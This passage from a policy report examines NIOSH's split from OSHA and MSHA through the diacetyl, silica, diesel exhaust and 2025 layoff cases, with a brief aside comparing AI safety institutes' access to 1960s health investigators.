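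In 1986, NIOSH had reported a similar problem at an Indiana company that mixed flavorings for bakeries. Two young workers there had developed bronchiolitis obliterans within five months of starting. Neither had ever smoked, and one suspected a "cinnabutter" flavoring. The first of the Jasper workers fell ill in 1993. Good access to one factory evidently did not ensure that anyone would recognize the danger at another.

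### What changed at the plant

NIOSH gave the mixers respirators, helped train them, and in January 2001 assessed how the plant could control the vapors. Its staff returned seven times between April 2001 and August 2003 to measure the air and test people's lungs. Kreiss and colleagues thanked the company's managers for their "excellent cooperation."

The company isolated the mixing room and the heated tanks from the packaging area and improved the ventilation. The average diacetyl concentration in the mixing room then fell from 38 parts per million to 0.46, and packaging machine operators' exposure fell from 1.69 parts per million to 0.002 (Kanwal, Kullman and colleagues, 2006, *NIOSH Health Hazard Evaluation Report*).

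Workers hired before the first survey did not recover, as expected with a disease that scars the lungs. Those hired later did better. Among workers who took at least three breathing tests, 7 percent of the later hires had a marked decline in lung function, compared with 22 percent of the earlier ones. This gap probably exaggerates the benefit, because NIOSH followed the later hires for less time.

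The mixers were still in danger. Nine of the people NIOSH tested had worked as mixers after the first survey, and four of them had marked declines in lung function. One lost 2.8 liters of lung capacity in less than three years, more than half of it after leaving the mixing room. In January 2006 NIOSH was still recommending a closed system that would keep mixers from handling open containers of flavoring, but it had no power to order one.

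Other employers also seem to have followed much of NIOSH's advice. Robbins, then NIOSH's director, testified in 1980 that over 90 percent of the people interviewed for an assessment of the program reported full or partial compliance. But partial compliance could include employers who made only a few of the recommended changes, and compliance appeared to depend on what the changes would cost. Robbins also had an interest in showing that the program worked.

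The National Research Council's *The Health Hazard Evaluation Program at NIOSH* (2009), a more independent assessment, found that the program played a key role in dealing with new and widespread hazards. The reviewers gave the program 4 out of 5 for both relevance and impact, according to NIOSH's *Plan to Implement the National Academies Program Evaluation Recommendations* (2010). In a survey cited by the National Academies, 82 percent of respondents called their evaluation good or excellent a year after its report came out. These figures suggest that people valued the program, but they do not measure how often employers refused to let NIOSH in or withheld records.

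### From one plant to a national limit

NIOSH investigated other popcorn plants and found sick workers there too. In December 2003 it published an alert for employers and workers who made or used flavorings. In July 2006 two unions, the United Food and Commercial Workers and the Teamsters, petitioned OSHA for an emergency standard on diacetyl. OSHA denied the petition in September 2007 and said it would use the ordinary rulemaking process instead.

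By then OSHA had also started a national program of inspections at microwave popcorn plants, citing NIOSH's final report on Jasper as the reason. OSHA inspected the Jasper plant itself on August 24, 2007. SafetyRecord's *Inspection #310934914*, which reproduces OSHA's data, lists four serious violations and $3,001 in penalties. The penalties were small, and the violations may not have involved butter flavoring. But the plant's managers had cooperated with NIOSH's researchers for years, and the researchers' report helped bring inspectors to their industry. Other employers now had an actual example, as well as the wording of the Act, to make them wary of NIOSH.

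OSHA published an early notice of a diacetyl rule in January 2009, asking for information, and withdrew it in March. The new labor secretary said the withdrawal would speed up the rule by letting OSHA move straight to consulting small businesses, but OSHA never proposed a rule.

In October 2016 NIOSH sent OSHA a criteria document recommending a limit for diacetyl of 5 parts per billion, averaged over a working day. The packaging area in Jasper was below this limit by 2003, but the air in the mixing room still contained about 90 times the limit. The document also recommended a limit for 2,3-pentanedione, a similar chemical that some manufacturers had begun using instead. The United States still has no binding federal limit for either chemical.

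Part of the delay came from NIOSH, which took 16 years from its first visit to Jasper to recommend an exposure limit for diacetyl. Within weeks of that visit, it could tell one plant to fix its ventilation, knowing only that something in the flavoring was probably dangerous. A national limit required an estimate of how much diacetyl was safe, which took far more evidence.

### The right of entry and the absence of fines

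Since 1970 NIOSH has had a legal right to enter workplaces and no power to fine employers, so it is hard to tell from its record which of these gets it access. The years before 1970 are more useful, because federal health investigators could not fine employers then either but had no right of entry, and they often had to promise secrecy to get in. In Jasper, NIOSH could name the company. Most AI safety institutes need consent to get access, so they are closer to the investigators of the 1960s than to NIOSH.

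Even this comparison is confounded, because the same Act also created OSHA. Some employers may have cooperated more with NIOSH because they wanted to fix problems before an OSHA inspector found them.

One could isolate the effect of fines by comparing how employers treat NIOSH and OSHA, which have almost the same powers of entry. A case at a bathtub factory in Lancaster, Texas, comes close to this comparison. Porter (1981), in *United States v. Lasco Industries*, describes how OSHA inspected the factory in June 1980 and found that one suspect chemical was within its limit. In October a toxicologist told NIOSH about four workers with nerve damage. NIOSH asked OSHA for its inspection results, then sent a physician and an industrial hygienist. The plant manager showed them around and let them take photographs. After talking to his superiors, however, he refused to give them medical and personnel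 records, so NIOSH had to go to court.

The company may have objected to what was requested rather than who requested it, since years of personal files are more sensitive than air samples. No one appears to have compared how often employers refuse NIOSH and OSHA when both ask for the same thing, so the claim that firms are more open with researchers who cannot punish them is plausible but largely untested.

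There is better evidence that legal powers matter. General Motors and Westinghouse withheld records from NIOSH even though it could not fine them, and the courts upheld its right to demand the records. The managers in Jasper cooperated, but OSHA had no limit on diacetyl that they could have exceeded, and a state health department already knew that at least eight of their former employees were seriously ill. They might have opened the plant to almost anyone who could explain the illnesses.

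## The 42 years from a recommended silica limit to a binding one

OSHA has never set a limit for diacetyl, which counts against the premise that a separate research body's findings still shape the rules. Silica dust is a fairer test because OSHA did adopt the limit that NIOSH recommended in 1974, though it didn't issue the rule until 2016.

Silica is the main ingredient of ordinary sand and is common in stone and concrete. Drilling, cutting or crushing these materials releases particles small enough to reach deep into the lungs, where they cause scarring. The resulting disease, silicosis, has no cure and can kill. Silica dust also causes lung cancer, emphysema and kidney disease.

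Doctors knew about silicosis long before 1974. The Congressional Research Service's *Respirable Crystalline Silica in the Workplace* (2016) calls the exposure of workers digging the Hawk's Nest Tunnel in West Virginia in the early 1930s one of the deadliest incidents of occupational disease in American history. The main question with silica was how much dust to allow, whereas researchers at the popcorn plant in Jasper first had to find out what was making people ill.

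### From the recommendation to the rule

OSHA adopted its first silica limits in 1971 without requiring employers to monitor the air or examine workers. In 1974 NIOSH recommended a limit of 50 micrograms per cubic meter of air, averaged over a working day of up to 10 hours. This was about half of what OSHA then allowed in general industry. NIOSH also recommended air monitoring and medical checks. The same year OSHA published an advance notice of a rule based on these recommendations, but no proposal followed, according to *OSHA Amends Existing Standards for Occupational Exposure to Respirable Crystalline Silica*, by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond.

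OSHA's staff started again in 1997. The White House budget office later held their draft for more than two years, releasing it on August 23, 2013, according to Silica-Safe's *rulemaking history and timeline*. OSHA then published its proposal, and on March 24, 2016, it announced the final rule, which set the limit at 50 micrograms, averaged over eight hours. Construction companies and other industry groups challenged the rule, but an appeals court upheld the limit in December 2017.

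OSHA estimated that the rule would save more than 600 lives and prevent more than 900 cases of silicosis a year, according to Safety+Health's *OSHA releases long-awaited final rule on silica*. Multiplying these figures by 42 would not give an accurate toll for the delay, because the number of people working with silica and the amount they breathed changed over the decades. Silica-related diseases also take years to develop, so a lower limit saves few lives at first. But even a much smaller toll would mean the delay did great harm.

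NIOSH therefore got exactly the number it wanted, but it had far less influence over when the rule arrived.

### Where the years went

More than half of the 42 years had passed before OSHA's staff began the work that led to the final rule. They then spent about 14 years preparing a draft proposal. The White House spent more than two years reviewing it, and OSHA took another two and a half to turn the proposal into a final rule.

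The best account of why OSHA is slow is *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO interviewed current and former officials, as well as experts representing workers and employers. They often blamed the courts, above all a 1980 Supreme Court decision on benzene. The Court struck down OSHA's new exposure limit for benzene because OSHA had not first determined that workers faced a "significant risk" of harm under the existing limit. OSHA took another seven years to issue a permanent benzene standard.

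Since then OSHA has generally prepared a quantitative risk assessment for each health standard. For a hypothetical solvent, OSHA might estimate that 30 of every 1,000 workers exposed at the current limit throughout their careers will develop liver disease, and that a lower limit would reduce this to 4. A NIOSH criteria document only has to identify a safe level of exposure, which does not require estimating how many people the current limit harms. After 1980, OSHA could therefore agree with a NIOSH recommendation and still lack much of the evidence needed to adopt it.

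OSHA tried to save time by handling many substances together. In January 1989, after about 15 months of work, it issued one rule that set or updated limits for more than 400 air contaminants and lowered 212 existing limits. In 1992 a federal appeals court struck down the whole rule because OSHA had not shown for each substance that current exposures posed a significant risk and that the new limit reduced the risk as far as feasible. Labor Department officials told GAO that the decision discouraged them from combining standards again.

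The benzene decision probably made OSHA's work on silica take much longer once the agency returned to it, but it cannot explain why OSHA did nothing with its silica notice between 1974 and 1980.

OSHA must also show that a standard is technically and economically feasible. The courts require it to do this industry by industry, which is a lot of work for silica because the dust occurs in foundries, in glassworks and on building sites. To see what controls are possible, OSHA's staff and contractors visit workplaces and often take air samples all day. They generally visit with the employer's permission instead of using OSHA's inspection powers, and NIOSH has sometimes helped to arrange the visits. This slightly supports the idea that research needs a gentler approach than enforcement, though GAO did not report that employers refused visits because they feared fines.

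Other steps added months or years. OSHA officials estimated that the legally required consultation with small businesses takes about eight months, and that getting White House approval for an industry survey takes at least a year. A witness at the Senate hearing described in Littler's *Senate Hearing Examines Problems with Pace of OSHA Rulemaking* said White House review of a rule can take from a few months to a few years.

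OSHA's priorities also changed with its leaders, who typically served about three years. In the late 1990s, it assigned nearly 50 full-time staff from its standards office to a rule on repetitive strain and similar injuries, which Congress later voided. A new standard usually gets a team of about five. Several other standards got less attention as a result. GAO did not say whether silica was one of them, but it may have been, since OSHA had begun its new silica project in 1997.

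### How much of the delay came from the split

GAO studied the 58 significant standards that OSHA issued between 1981 and 2010. They took an average of seven years and nine months from OSHA's first public step to the final rule. The quickest took 15 months and the slowest about 19 years. Silverstein (2012), a professor, told the Senate that more than a quarter took over ten years. The average understates how long OSHA takes, because it leaves out standards that OSHA had started but not finished, including silica.

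The Washington Times (2012) reported that, in GAO's comparison of agencies, OSHA's process for setting standards took about 50 percent longer than the EPA's and at least twice as long as the Transportation Department's. The EPA has its own research office, but it also works under different laws, so its speed doesn't show that OSHA would be faster with a research office of its own. For many air pollutants, Congress has listed the substances and set deadlines, and the EPA does not have to prove that each one is dangerous before it sets a standard. GAO thought that the agencies it studied in detail differed too much from OSHA to serve as models.

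GAO found that OSHA made poor use of NIOSH. OSHA's staff considered NIOSH's input case by case and did not routinely work with its scientists on risk. For hexavalent chromium, a metal compound, each agency did its own risk assessment. They cooperated better on silica. NIOSH's engineers had studied dust control for years and helped OSHA analyze which controls were feasible. In 2011 the two agencies agreed that NIOSH would do the risk assessment for a diacetyl standard. GAO recommended a broader formal agreement, and both agencies' departments accepted the recommendation.

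OSHA officials thought that working with NIOSH on risk assessments could shorten the development of a standard by several months, a useful reduction but a small one compared with the average of 93 months. GAO found that health standards took about six years and four months, compared with eight and a half years for safety standards on subjects like scaffolding. If poor coordination with NIOSH were the main problem, health standards would probably take longer than safety standards, since they depend more on medical research. Part of the difference comes from deadlines set by Congress or the courts, which applied to 6 of the 23 health standards but only 3 of the 35 safety standards.

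These comparisons don't rule out a larger effect from separating NIOSH and OSHA. If NIOSH had been part of OSHA, its scientists might have persuaded the agency to return to silica before 1997. But a director opposed to a silica rule might also have stopped them from recommending one. EHS Today's *GAO Chief* reported that GAO's lead witness admitted her office could not always tell why a standard had taken so long.

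### A regulator that has to answer

Mines offer a natural comparison because they have the same split between research and enforcement, but under a different law. NIOSH also does research for the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), another Labor Department agency, which regulates mines and enforces the rules.

Under the Mine Act of 1977, MSHA has a duty to respond to NIOSH. The text is in the U.S. Code's *Mineral Lands and Mining*. When NIOSH recommends a rule and supplies its criteria, the labor secretary has 60 days to do one of three things:

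- refer the recommendation to an advisory committee
- publish it as a proposed rule
- publish a decision not to propose it, with reasons

MSHA has other advantages over OSHA. It regulates one industry and must inspect every mine at least twice a year, so its staff know the workplaces. NIOSH has a research group devoted to mining. The courts are supposed to review MSHA's standards less strictly than OSHA's, and they have held that the Mine Act does not contain the "significant risk" test from the benzene decision.

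These differences matter when a regulator wants to act quickly. Between 1987 and 2012, MSHA issued five emergency standards, and nobody challenged them in court. OSHA issued nine by 1983 and none between then and 2012, and courts blocked or struck down five of the nine at least in part. In one case, OSHA estimated that lowering the asbestos limit for six months would prevent at least 80 eventual deaths, but the court found the estimate too uncertain.

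With all this in its favor, MSHA might have been expected to adopt NIOSH's silica limit before OSHA did. It took eight years longer.

NIOSH made its 1974 recommendation before the Mine Act, but on November 7, 1995, it sent MSHA a criteria document on coal mine dust and asked it to halve the limits for both coal dust and silica. MSHA missed the deadline to respond because of a government shutdown (*Extension of Time for Response to a NIOSH Criteria Document*, 1996). In April 1996 it promised to propose a rule on both dusts, but said it would not fully develop the rule until an existing advisory committee had reported (*Response to National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) Criteria Document*, 1996).

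The committee's report that November advised MSHA to consider a lower limit for coal dust. An MSHA status table from about the end of 1997 still listed the NIOSH document as under review. In 2003 MSHA extended the comment period on a related proposal indefinitely to wait for NIOSH to test a personal dust monitor.

By 2006 silica was on MSHA's list of long-term actions. MSHA's *Unified Agenda* (2006) gives the date of the first step as "To Be Determined" and the legal deadline as "None." MSHA proposed a lower coal dust limit in *Lowering Miners' Exposure to Respirable Coal Mine Dust* (2010), which acknowledged that black lung was becoming more common and that advanced disease occurred even in younger miners. MSHA did not ask the public for information about a new silica rule until 2019.

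MSHA set the silica limit at 50 micrograms for all mines in *Lowering Miners' Exposure to Respirable Crystalline Silica and Improving Respiratory Protection* (2024). MSHA expected the rule to prevent 531 deaths and 1,836 cases of silicosis over 60 years. The rule came more than 28 years after the criteria document, to which MSHA had to respond within 60 days.

Even then, mines did not have to meet the limit. Coal mines were due to comply by April 14, 2025, but three days earlier a federal appeals court suspended the compliance deadlines at the request of industry groups (Federal Register, 2026). MSHA took "no position" on the request (Fisher Phillips, *MSHA's Silica Rule Enforcement on Pause*). In April 2026 MSHA delayed compliance indefinitely for metal and nonmetal mines too (Bloomberg Law, *Mine Safety Agency Postpones Biden-Era Silica Rule for Mines*, 2026). Meanwhile, MSHA has continued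 to enforce the older limits, which allow about 100 micrograms for quartz, the most common form of silica.

In November 2026 MSHA proposed to amend the rule, keeping the limit of 50 but changing the requirements for monitoring, medical checks and respirators (gHale, 2026, *Updated Silica Dust Rule for Miners*). *Federal mine regulators move to loosen a major black lung safety rule* (Hicks, 2026) reports that mines would get more discretion over monitoring, and that groups working to prevent black lung called the changes an "earlier death sentence." The limit does little for miners if nobody measures the dust. Opponents may have grounds to sue, because the Mine Act forbids a new standard from reducing the protection given by an existing one, though MSHA could reply that the 2024 rule never went fully into effect.

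The duty to respond led MSHA to commit publicly to a rule within six months of receiving the criteria document, whereas the 1970 Act let OSHA take no further action on its 1974 notice. But the duty ends once the secretary has given one of the three answers, and one of them is to send the question to a committee. The Mine Act sets further deadlines for the steps after a committee's report or a proposal, but this section of the law provides no penalty for missing them and bars challenges to a finished standard on the ground that it came late.

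Deadlines for the rule itself seem to work better. Congress or the courts set time frames for 9 of the 58 standards GAO studied, and OSHA finished these in about 55 months on average, roughly half the time it took for the others. The comparison probably overstates the effect of deadlines, because Congress is more likely to set one for a rule that already has support and may also simplify the process. When it gave OSHA six months to revise its standard on blood-borne diseases, for example, it also excused the agency from the usual procedures. MSHA officials warned that deadlines can take attention away from other hazards.

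### Heat and the other recommendations

Heat rules have been delayed even longer than the silica limit. NIOSH published its first criteria document on heat stress in 1972 and has revised it since. Heat can kill workers within hours, and in September 2011 OSHA received a petition for an emergency standard. OSHA instead relied mainly on education, including training materials and radio announcements for farm workers, with some targeted enforcement. It did not propose a heat rule until 2024, 52 years after NIOSH's first recommendation.

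An exact count of the NIOSH recommendations that became binding is hard to find, but the available figures give a rough upper limit. OSHA set permanent health standards for 23 substances or processes in its first ten years. GAO's list for 1981 to 2010 contains standards for 11 individual substances, not counting the bulk update that the court struck down. Several of those 11, such as asbestos, were probably among the original 23. So even if NIOSH had recommended every one of these standards, OSHA had acted on at most 34 substances or processes by 2010. NIOSH had already covered more than 90 subjects by 1982. A few more recommendations may have become binding through broader standards, such as the one on noise.

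The ceiling does not measure how closely OSHA followed NIOSH's numbers. An unadopted recommendation is not necessarily a failure, since it may have concerned a hazard that few workers faced or a limit that industry could not meet.

### Influence without legal force

A recommendation can also change what employers do without becoming a rule. Finklea said the early criteria documents had done this. OSHA's officials said that once the danger of diacetyl became clear, manufacturers improved ventilation, used less of the chemical or replaced it.

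NIOSH's findings could also support citations for recognized hazards that no standard covers. OSHA issued such a citation after a crowd of about 2,000 shoppers trampled a Walmart worker to death in 2008. But these cases take a lot of OSHA's resources, and they are hardest to bring when a hazard is just emerging, which is when the rules are most likely to lag behind NIOSH's findings.

Insurers and civil courts might add to the pressure. An insurer could charge a stone-cutting firm more if its dust levels exceeded NIOSH's limit, and a lawyer for a sick worker could ask why the firm ignored a limit that had been public for decades. These effects are plausible, but nobody in GAO's study seems to have measured them.

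For silica, at least, recommendations were not enough. When OSHA made the limit of 50 micrograms binding, 42 years after NIOSH recommended it, OSHA expected the change to save more than 600 lives a year. It would have saved hardly anyone if employers had already been keeping dust below that limit.

Voluntary action by some employers can even weaken the case for a rule that would bind the rest. To issue an emergency standard, OSHA has to show that it is necessary. OSHA officials told GAO that they could probably have proved that diacetyl put workers in grave danger, but that the manufacturers' quick response left them with less evidence that an emergency standard was needed.

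## Pressure on NIOSH from industry, Congress and the 2025 layoffs

NIOSH cannot order a company to reduce dust or fumes, but its findings can lead to rules and lawsuits, so companies may have good reason to fight the findings. Mining companies spent more than 15 years trying to control what NIOSH published about diesel exhaust, and they delayed the results but could not stop them. The government itself posed a greater threat in April 2025, when the health department began laying off about 90 percent of NIOSH's staff.

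### The diesel exhaust study

Many mines run diesel machines underground, where the exhaust builds up. In the 1990s NIOSH and the National Cancer Institute began studying whether it gave miners lung cancer. Most earlier studies had found a modest increase in risk, but according to *The Diesel Exhaust in Miners study* (2012), none had combined measurements of past exposure with enough people to show how the risk changed with dose.

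The researchers followed 12,315 workers at eight facilities that mined minerals other than coal. They estimated how much exhaust each worker had breathed, using elemental carbon, a component of soot, as a marker. Lung cancer killed 26 percent more of these workers than general death rates would predict.

That figure alone cannot rule out smoking as the cause, because miners may smoke more than other people. The researchers therefore compared 198 workers who had died of lung cancer with 562 who were still alive when the worker they were matched with died, adjusting for smoking and other differences. According to NIH's summary, *Diesel Exhaust and Lung Cancer Deaths in Miners* (2012), they found that heavy exposure to diesel exhaust increased the risk of dying from lung cancer.

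The fight over the study began before the research started, after MSHA, the mine safety regulator, signaled that it intended to regulate diesel exhaust. A coalition of mining companies, the Methane Awareness Resource Group, hired the Washington law firm Patton Boggs and challenged NIOSH's arrangements for outside scientists to review its plans. According to the Center for Effective Government, NIOSH had mistakenly sent the reviewers' charter to the wrong committee of Congress. The companies argued that this error harmed them. A federal judge in Louisiana barred NIOSH three times from publishing results until industry representatives had reviewed the research.

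Some members of Congress took the companies' side. Monforton (2011) describes how House Republicans William Goodling, who chaired the House labor committee, and Cass Ballenger, who chaired one of its subcommittees, submitted affidavits supporting the lawsuit in the 1990s. In 2001 the court ordered the researchers to send documents to the committee before releasing them to the public. Ten years later the committee demanded that the researchers also give their draft reports to the mining coalition.

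According to the Center for Public Integrity's *Landmark diesel exhaust study stalled amid industry and congressional objections*, by February 2012 a judge had upheld the right of both industry and Congress to see the study material and had held the health department in contempt for not producing all of it. The same month, editors of at least four scientific journals said that a Patton Boggs lawyer had written to warn them against publishing the data (Society of Environmental Journalists' *Mining Industry Threatens Journals To Keep Diesel Exposure Data Secret* (2012)). The study's main results were published in March.

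The coalition's lawyers told the court that publication was "likely to spawn public concerns, regulatory actions, and lawsuits," the Daily Herald reported. Separating research from enforcement is supposed to remove this kind of pressure, but NIOSH faced it anyway. NIOSH had no power to regulate the mines, but MSHA did, and the companies did not want to wait until MSHA had the evidence to use it.

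Lawyers for the industry also attacked the science. Stewart and Savit objected that the researchers had used air surveys from 1998 to 2001 to estimate exposures as far back as 1947. This is a weakness, because errors in the estimates could distort the apparent relationship between dose and disease. But the overall excess of lung cancer deaths does not depend on those estimates. *Diesel Exhaust Exposure and Cause-Specific Mortality*, which followed the same workers for another 18 years, found 409 lung cancer deaths, 24 percent more than expected.

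NIOSH therefore published its findings, and they have held up fairly well. Publication came years late, though a study like this takes a long time even if nobody sues.

During this dispute, Ballenger also sponsored a 1995 House bill to abolish NIOSH, but it did not become law. Congress instead enlarged NIOSH the next year by giving it the safety research of the Bureau of Mines, which was closing.

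### The notices of April 2025

On March 31, 2025, the Department of Health and Human Services (2025) formally notified a union that it would lay off employees, probably effective June 30. The units listed included the branches that tested respirators and a grant program for commercial fishing safety. NIOSH's staff began receiving their notices by email at 5 a.m. the next day. The director, John Howard, received one, according to *NIOSH Decimated by Staffing Cuts* (2025) by AIHA, an association of workplace health professionals.

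Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. was cutting 10,000 jobs across the department. Reports disagree on how many of these were at NIOSH, partly because they count its staff differently. CBS News' *RFK Jr.'s layoffs expected to gut worker safety agency NIOSH, officials say* reported about 873 cuts, or at least two-thirds of the staff. AIHA expected fewer than 150 people to remain out of about 1,400, counting part-time employees. Healthcare Dive later reported that Kennedy had sought to dismiss at least 900 of about 1,000.

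The department planned to keep only two of NIOSH's functions. One was the World Trade Center Health Program, which provides care for people who became ill after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The other was its support for a program that compensates people whose work on nuclear weapons made them sick.

A second round of layoff notices followed in early May. CBS News reported that employees in both rounds were told their duties were unnecessary or "virtually identical to duties being performed elsewhere in the agency." The claim of duplication is doubtful, since no other federal agency does NIOSH's job. The layoffs effectively closed NIOSH's laboratory in Spokane, Washington, according to *Mass Firings in Spokane and Beyond* (2025), a report by Democratic Sen. Murray's staff.

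Several services stopped within weeks. NIOSH stopped accepting new requests for health hazard evaluations, and its respirator laboratory halted work with around 100 applications pending. Unlike the rest of NIOSH, the laboratory does more than advise, because OSHA requires employers to use NIOSH-approved respirators. Manufacturers could not get new models approved anywhere else.

The layoffs also interrupted a health program for coal miners. NIOSH screens miners for black lung, a disease caused by dust, and a miner with early signs of it can apply for a transfer to a less dusty job. Harry Wiley, a West Virginia miner with early-stage black lung, had applied for a transfer. He never received an answer and kept working underground, according to KFF Health News' *Feds Chop Enforcement Staff and Halt Rules Meant To Curb Black Lung*.

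### The lawsuit and the return of the staff

In April Wiley sued Kennedy on behalf of miners in his position. His main claim was that the layoffs broke the law governing how federal agencies make decisions (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Wiley v. Kennedy*). Judge Irene Berger heard evidence on May 7 and granted a preliminary injunction on May 13.

Tate reported that Berger ruled that only Congress could change a program it had authorized, and that closing this one would cause miners irreparable harm. She found overwhelming evidence that the department could not carry out its "mandatory statutory duties" unless it canceled the layoffs (Bloomberg Law's *HHS Must Restore Fired Coal Safety Researchers, Judge Says* (2025)). Her order covered everyone in NIOSH's Respiratory Health Division while the case continued.

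The next day Kennedy said the administration would bring back 328 NIOSH employees. The reinstatements extended well beyond the division covered by the court order. ASSP's *Department of Health and Human Services Reinstates Some NIOSH Positions* lists the respirator laboratory, the division that studies injuries and the one that works on compensation for nuclear weapons workers. It does not list the Cincinnati division that conducted most health hazard evaluations.

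Hundreds of other employees did not know for the rest of 2025 whether they would keep their jobs. On January 13, 2026, the department revoked all the remaining layoff notices. The employees' union credited nine months of organizing (AFGE, *Major Union Victory*, 2026), and ABC News reported that lawmakers and labor groups had also pressed for the earlier recall. Lawsuits were still pending and Congress was about to settle NIOSH's budget, so it is hard to tell which of these mattered most.

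The revocation gave people their jobs back, but some had probably retired or found other work by then. There seems to be no reliable public count of NIOSH's staff in late 2026. Its parent agency, the CDC, had lost 30 percent of its workforce and was hiring about one person for every six it had laid off or put on leave, according to a union analysis in ABC News' *CDC lags in hiring behind other health agencies after DOGE cuts* (2026). Even the World Trade Center program, which the department had meant to spare, had 83 employees for 120 authorized positions in July 2026 (Figueroa Hernandez, *Trump officials promised to fill WTC Health vacancies*, 2026).

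Howard got his job back within weeks of losing it. Figueroa Hernandez (2026) reported in *Trump administration to retain WTC Health leader for another term* that the administration appointed him to another six-year term in September 2026. A campaign by New York politicians of both parties, who valued him as head of the World Trade Center program, had protected him where the 1970 Act had not. In a letter published by Rep. Garbarino's office (2026), 27 members of Congress asked Kennedy to reappoint him. The letter covers the program's more than 140,000 members, who live in 434 of the 435 congressional districts, but not NIOSH's research on any other workplace.

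### OSHA in the same period

OSHA lost employees in 2025 through resignations and early retirements, but the Labor Department did not send most of them layoff notices. The difference is also clear in the budgets. The fiscal 2025 and 2026 figures below come from AIHA's *NIOSH, Other OEHS Agencies Funded for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). The figures for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, come from Safety+Health's *House Appropriations Committee approves bill that would cut safety agency budgets*.

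| | NIOSH | OSHA |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 budget | $362.8 million | $632.3 million |
| White House request for 2026 | $73 million | $582.4 million |
| 2026 budget passed by Congress | $366.8 million | $629.3 million |
| White House request for 2027 | $92.2 million | $582.4 million |
| House committee's bill for 2027 | $311.2 million | $576.9 million |

For 2026 the White House wanted to cut NIOSH's budget by 80 percent and OSHA's by 8 percent. Congress rejected both cuts and slightly raised NIOSH's funding. The Senate Appropriations Committee had voted 26 to 3, with support from both parties, for a bill that kept NIOSH's funding (AIHA's *Senate Committee Recommends Reinstating NIOSH Funding* (2025)).

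The White House tried again for 2027, proposing to cut NIOSH by 75 percent and OSHA by 7.5 percent. It also wanted to merge what remained of NIOSH into a new National Center for Chemicals and Toxins. This time the House committee also proposed cuts, of 15 percent to NIOSH and 8 percent to OSHA. The Senate committee did not release its draft until November 2026, so NIOSH began the fiscal year without a settled budget.

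In both years, the administration proposed to cut the research body about ten times as deeply as the enforcement agency. Congress prevented most of the cuts to NIOSH's budget but not the layoffs, which affected people's work long before the budget vote.

### Why OSHA fared better

NIOSH may have faced layoffs because it was in the health department, which Kennedy was reorganizing. The Labor Department, which includes OSHA, had no plan on the same scale. According to EPI's *HHS reinstates employees at gutted worker safety agency NIOSH*, layoffs and voluntary departures reduced the health department's staff by about a quarter. The cuts also reached the Food and Drug Administration, despite its strong enforcement powers. But the department-wide cuts do not explain why NIOSH was to lose nine-tenths of its staff. The White House submits the budget requests for both departments, and those show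 a similar gap between NIOSH and OSHA.

Another explanation is that the law requires enforcement agencies to do specific things, while a research body can usually choose what to study and when. Berger's ruling supports this, since the miners' program returned because Congress had made it mandatory. But the 1970 Act also requires NIOSH to respond to requests for hazard evaluations, and that requirement did not bring the evaluation program back in May. A legal duty may protect a program only if someone harmed by its loss can sue quickly. A sick miner waiting for a transfer had an obvious case, but it would be much harder to find a plaintiff harmed because NIOSH did not begin a study.

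Legal duties did not fully protect enforcement either. MSHA's inspections are mandatory, but KFF Health News reported that the administration had cut the agency's enforcement staff. For 2027 the White House requested a 10 percent cut to MSHA, somewhat more than it requested for OSHA.

Political support explains more about which parts of NIOSH survived. The programs for September 11 responders and nuclear weapons workers serve people who know they depend on them. Firefighters, coal miners and medical equipment manufacturers protested the layoffs, according to AP's *Layoffs threaten US firefighter cancer registry, mine research and mask lab* (2025). The 2027 request would keep the firefighters' cancer registry, mining research and respirator approval, but eliminate three broader lines of research and training that make up almost three-quarters of NIOSH's budget. Workers whose illness has no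 known cause, as in Jasper, do not yet know that this research could help them.

Political support explains much less of why OSHA did better than NIOSH, because NIOSH had unusually good relations with parts of industry. The safety equipment industry's trade association published a coalition letter, *Support the Health and Safety of America’s Workforce* (2026), asking Congress for the highest possible funding for both agencies. In *Downsizing’s Next Target*, Charlson and Ramchandani-Raj, two lawyers at the employer-side firm Littler, warned about the layoffs and called NIOSH the "test kitchen" of OSHA and MSHA. Some of this support was self-interested, since respirator makers need NIOSH to approve their products. But if business support had decided the outcome, NIOSH should have done better than OSHA, which fines businesses.

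The Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board is another, smaller case. It investigates chemical accidents and makes recommendations, but it cannot fine anyone, and it belongs to neither the health nor the Labor Department. The White House proposed to eliminate it in 2026, but Congress gave it $14 million, almost as much as the year before. This suggests that it is easier to propose closing agencies that only investigate and advise, wherever they sit in the government, perhaps because the harm takes longer to appear. If OSHA closed, a worker who reported a collapsing trench would get no inspector that day, but if NIOSH closed, people might not notice for years that another hazard like diacetyl had gone unidentified.

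OSHA may also have been less secure than its budget suggests. An administration that wants less regulation can keep inspectors and weaken the rules they enforce. In mine safety, the administration cut staff and also moved to loosen the silica rule. Perkins, Shelton and Kuhnline (2026), in *Who Pays the Price?*, a report by advocates for miners, contrast these decisions with more than $1 billion in government investment in the coal industry.

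NIOSH continued to publish findings that were awkward for the administration. In August 2026 it reported that 32.5 percent of long-serving underground coal miners in Central Appalachia had black lung. The rate had risen by more than 60 percent since NIOSH's 2018 report and was the highest since 1978. Berger's injunction may have made the report possible, because she ordered the department to restore the division that screens the miners.

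## How aviation, nuclear power and food safety divide the work

OSHA has acted on only a minority of NIOSH's recommendations, and in 2025 the government came close to shutting NIOSH down. Either problem could come from separating research from regulation, or merely from the way Congress wrote the 1970 Act. Other industries help to distinguish between these explanations, because their legislatures separated the two in different places and on different terms.

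### An investigator that the aviation regulator must answer

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), part of the US Transportation Department, writes aviation safety rules, certifies aircraft, fines airlines and runs air traffic control. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes and recommends changes, but cannot order them.

The NTSB opened inside the Transportation Department in 1967 with a staff of 185 and became fully independent on April 1, 1975, according to FleetOwner's *NTSB celebrates 50 years of saving lives*. While it was part of the department, the board was supposed to be impartial but depended on the department for money and administration. Congress ended this arrangement in 1974, reasoning that no agency could investigate accidents properly unless it was "totally separate and independent" from every other agency, according to the NTSB's *Annual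 Report to Congress 2025* (2025).

Like NIOSH, the NTSB does not need a company's consent to gather evidence. Its investigators can enter a crash site, test the wreckage and inspect records. They can also subpoena witnesses and documents, and ask a federal court to enforce the subpoena. But they rely heavily on the companies' expertise. The airline and the manufacturer usually send engineers to help establish the facts, though the NTSB excludes lawyers and insurers. The FAA also takes part, but the law bars it from helping to determine the probable cause.

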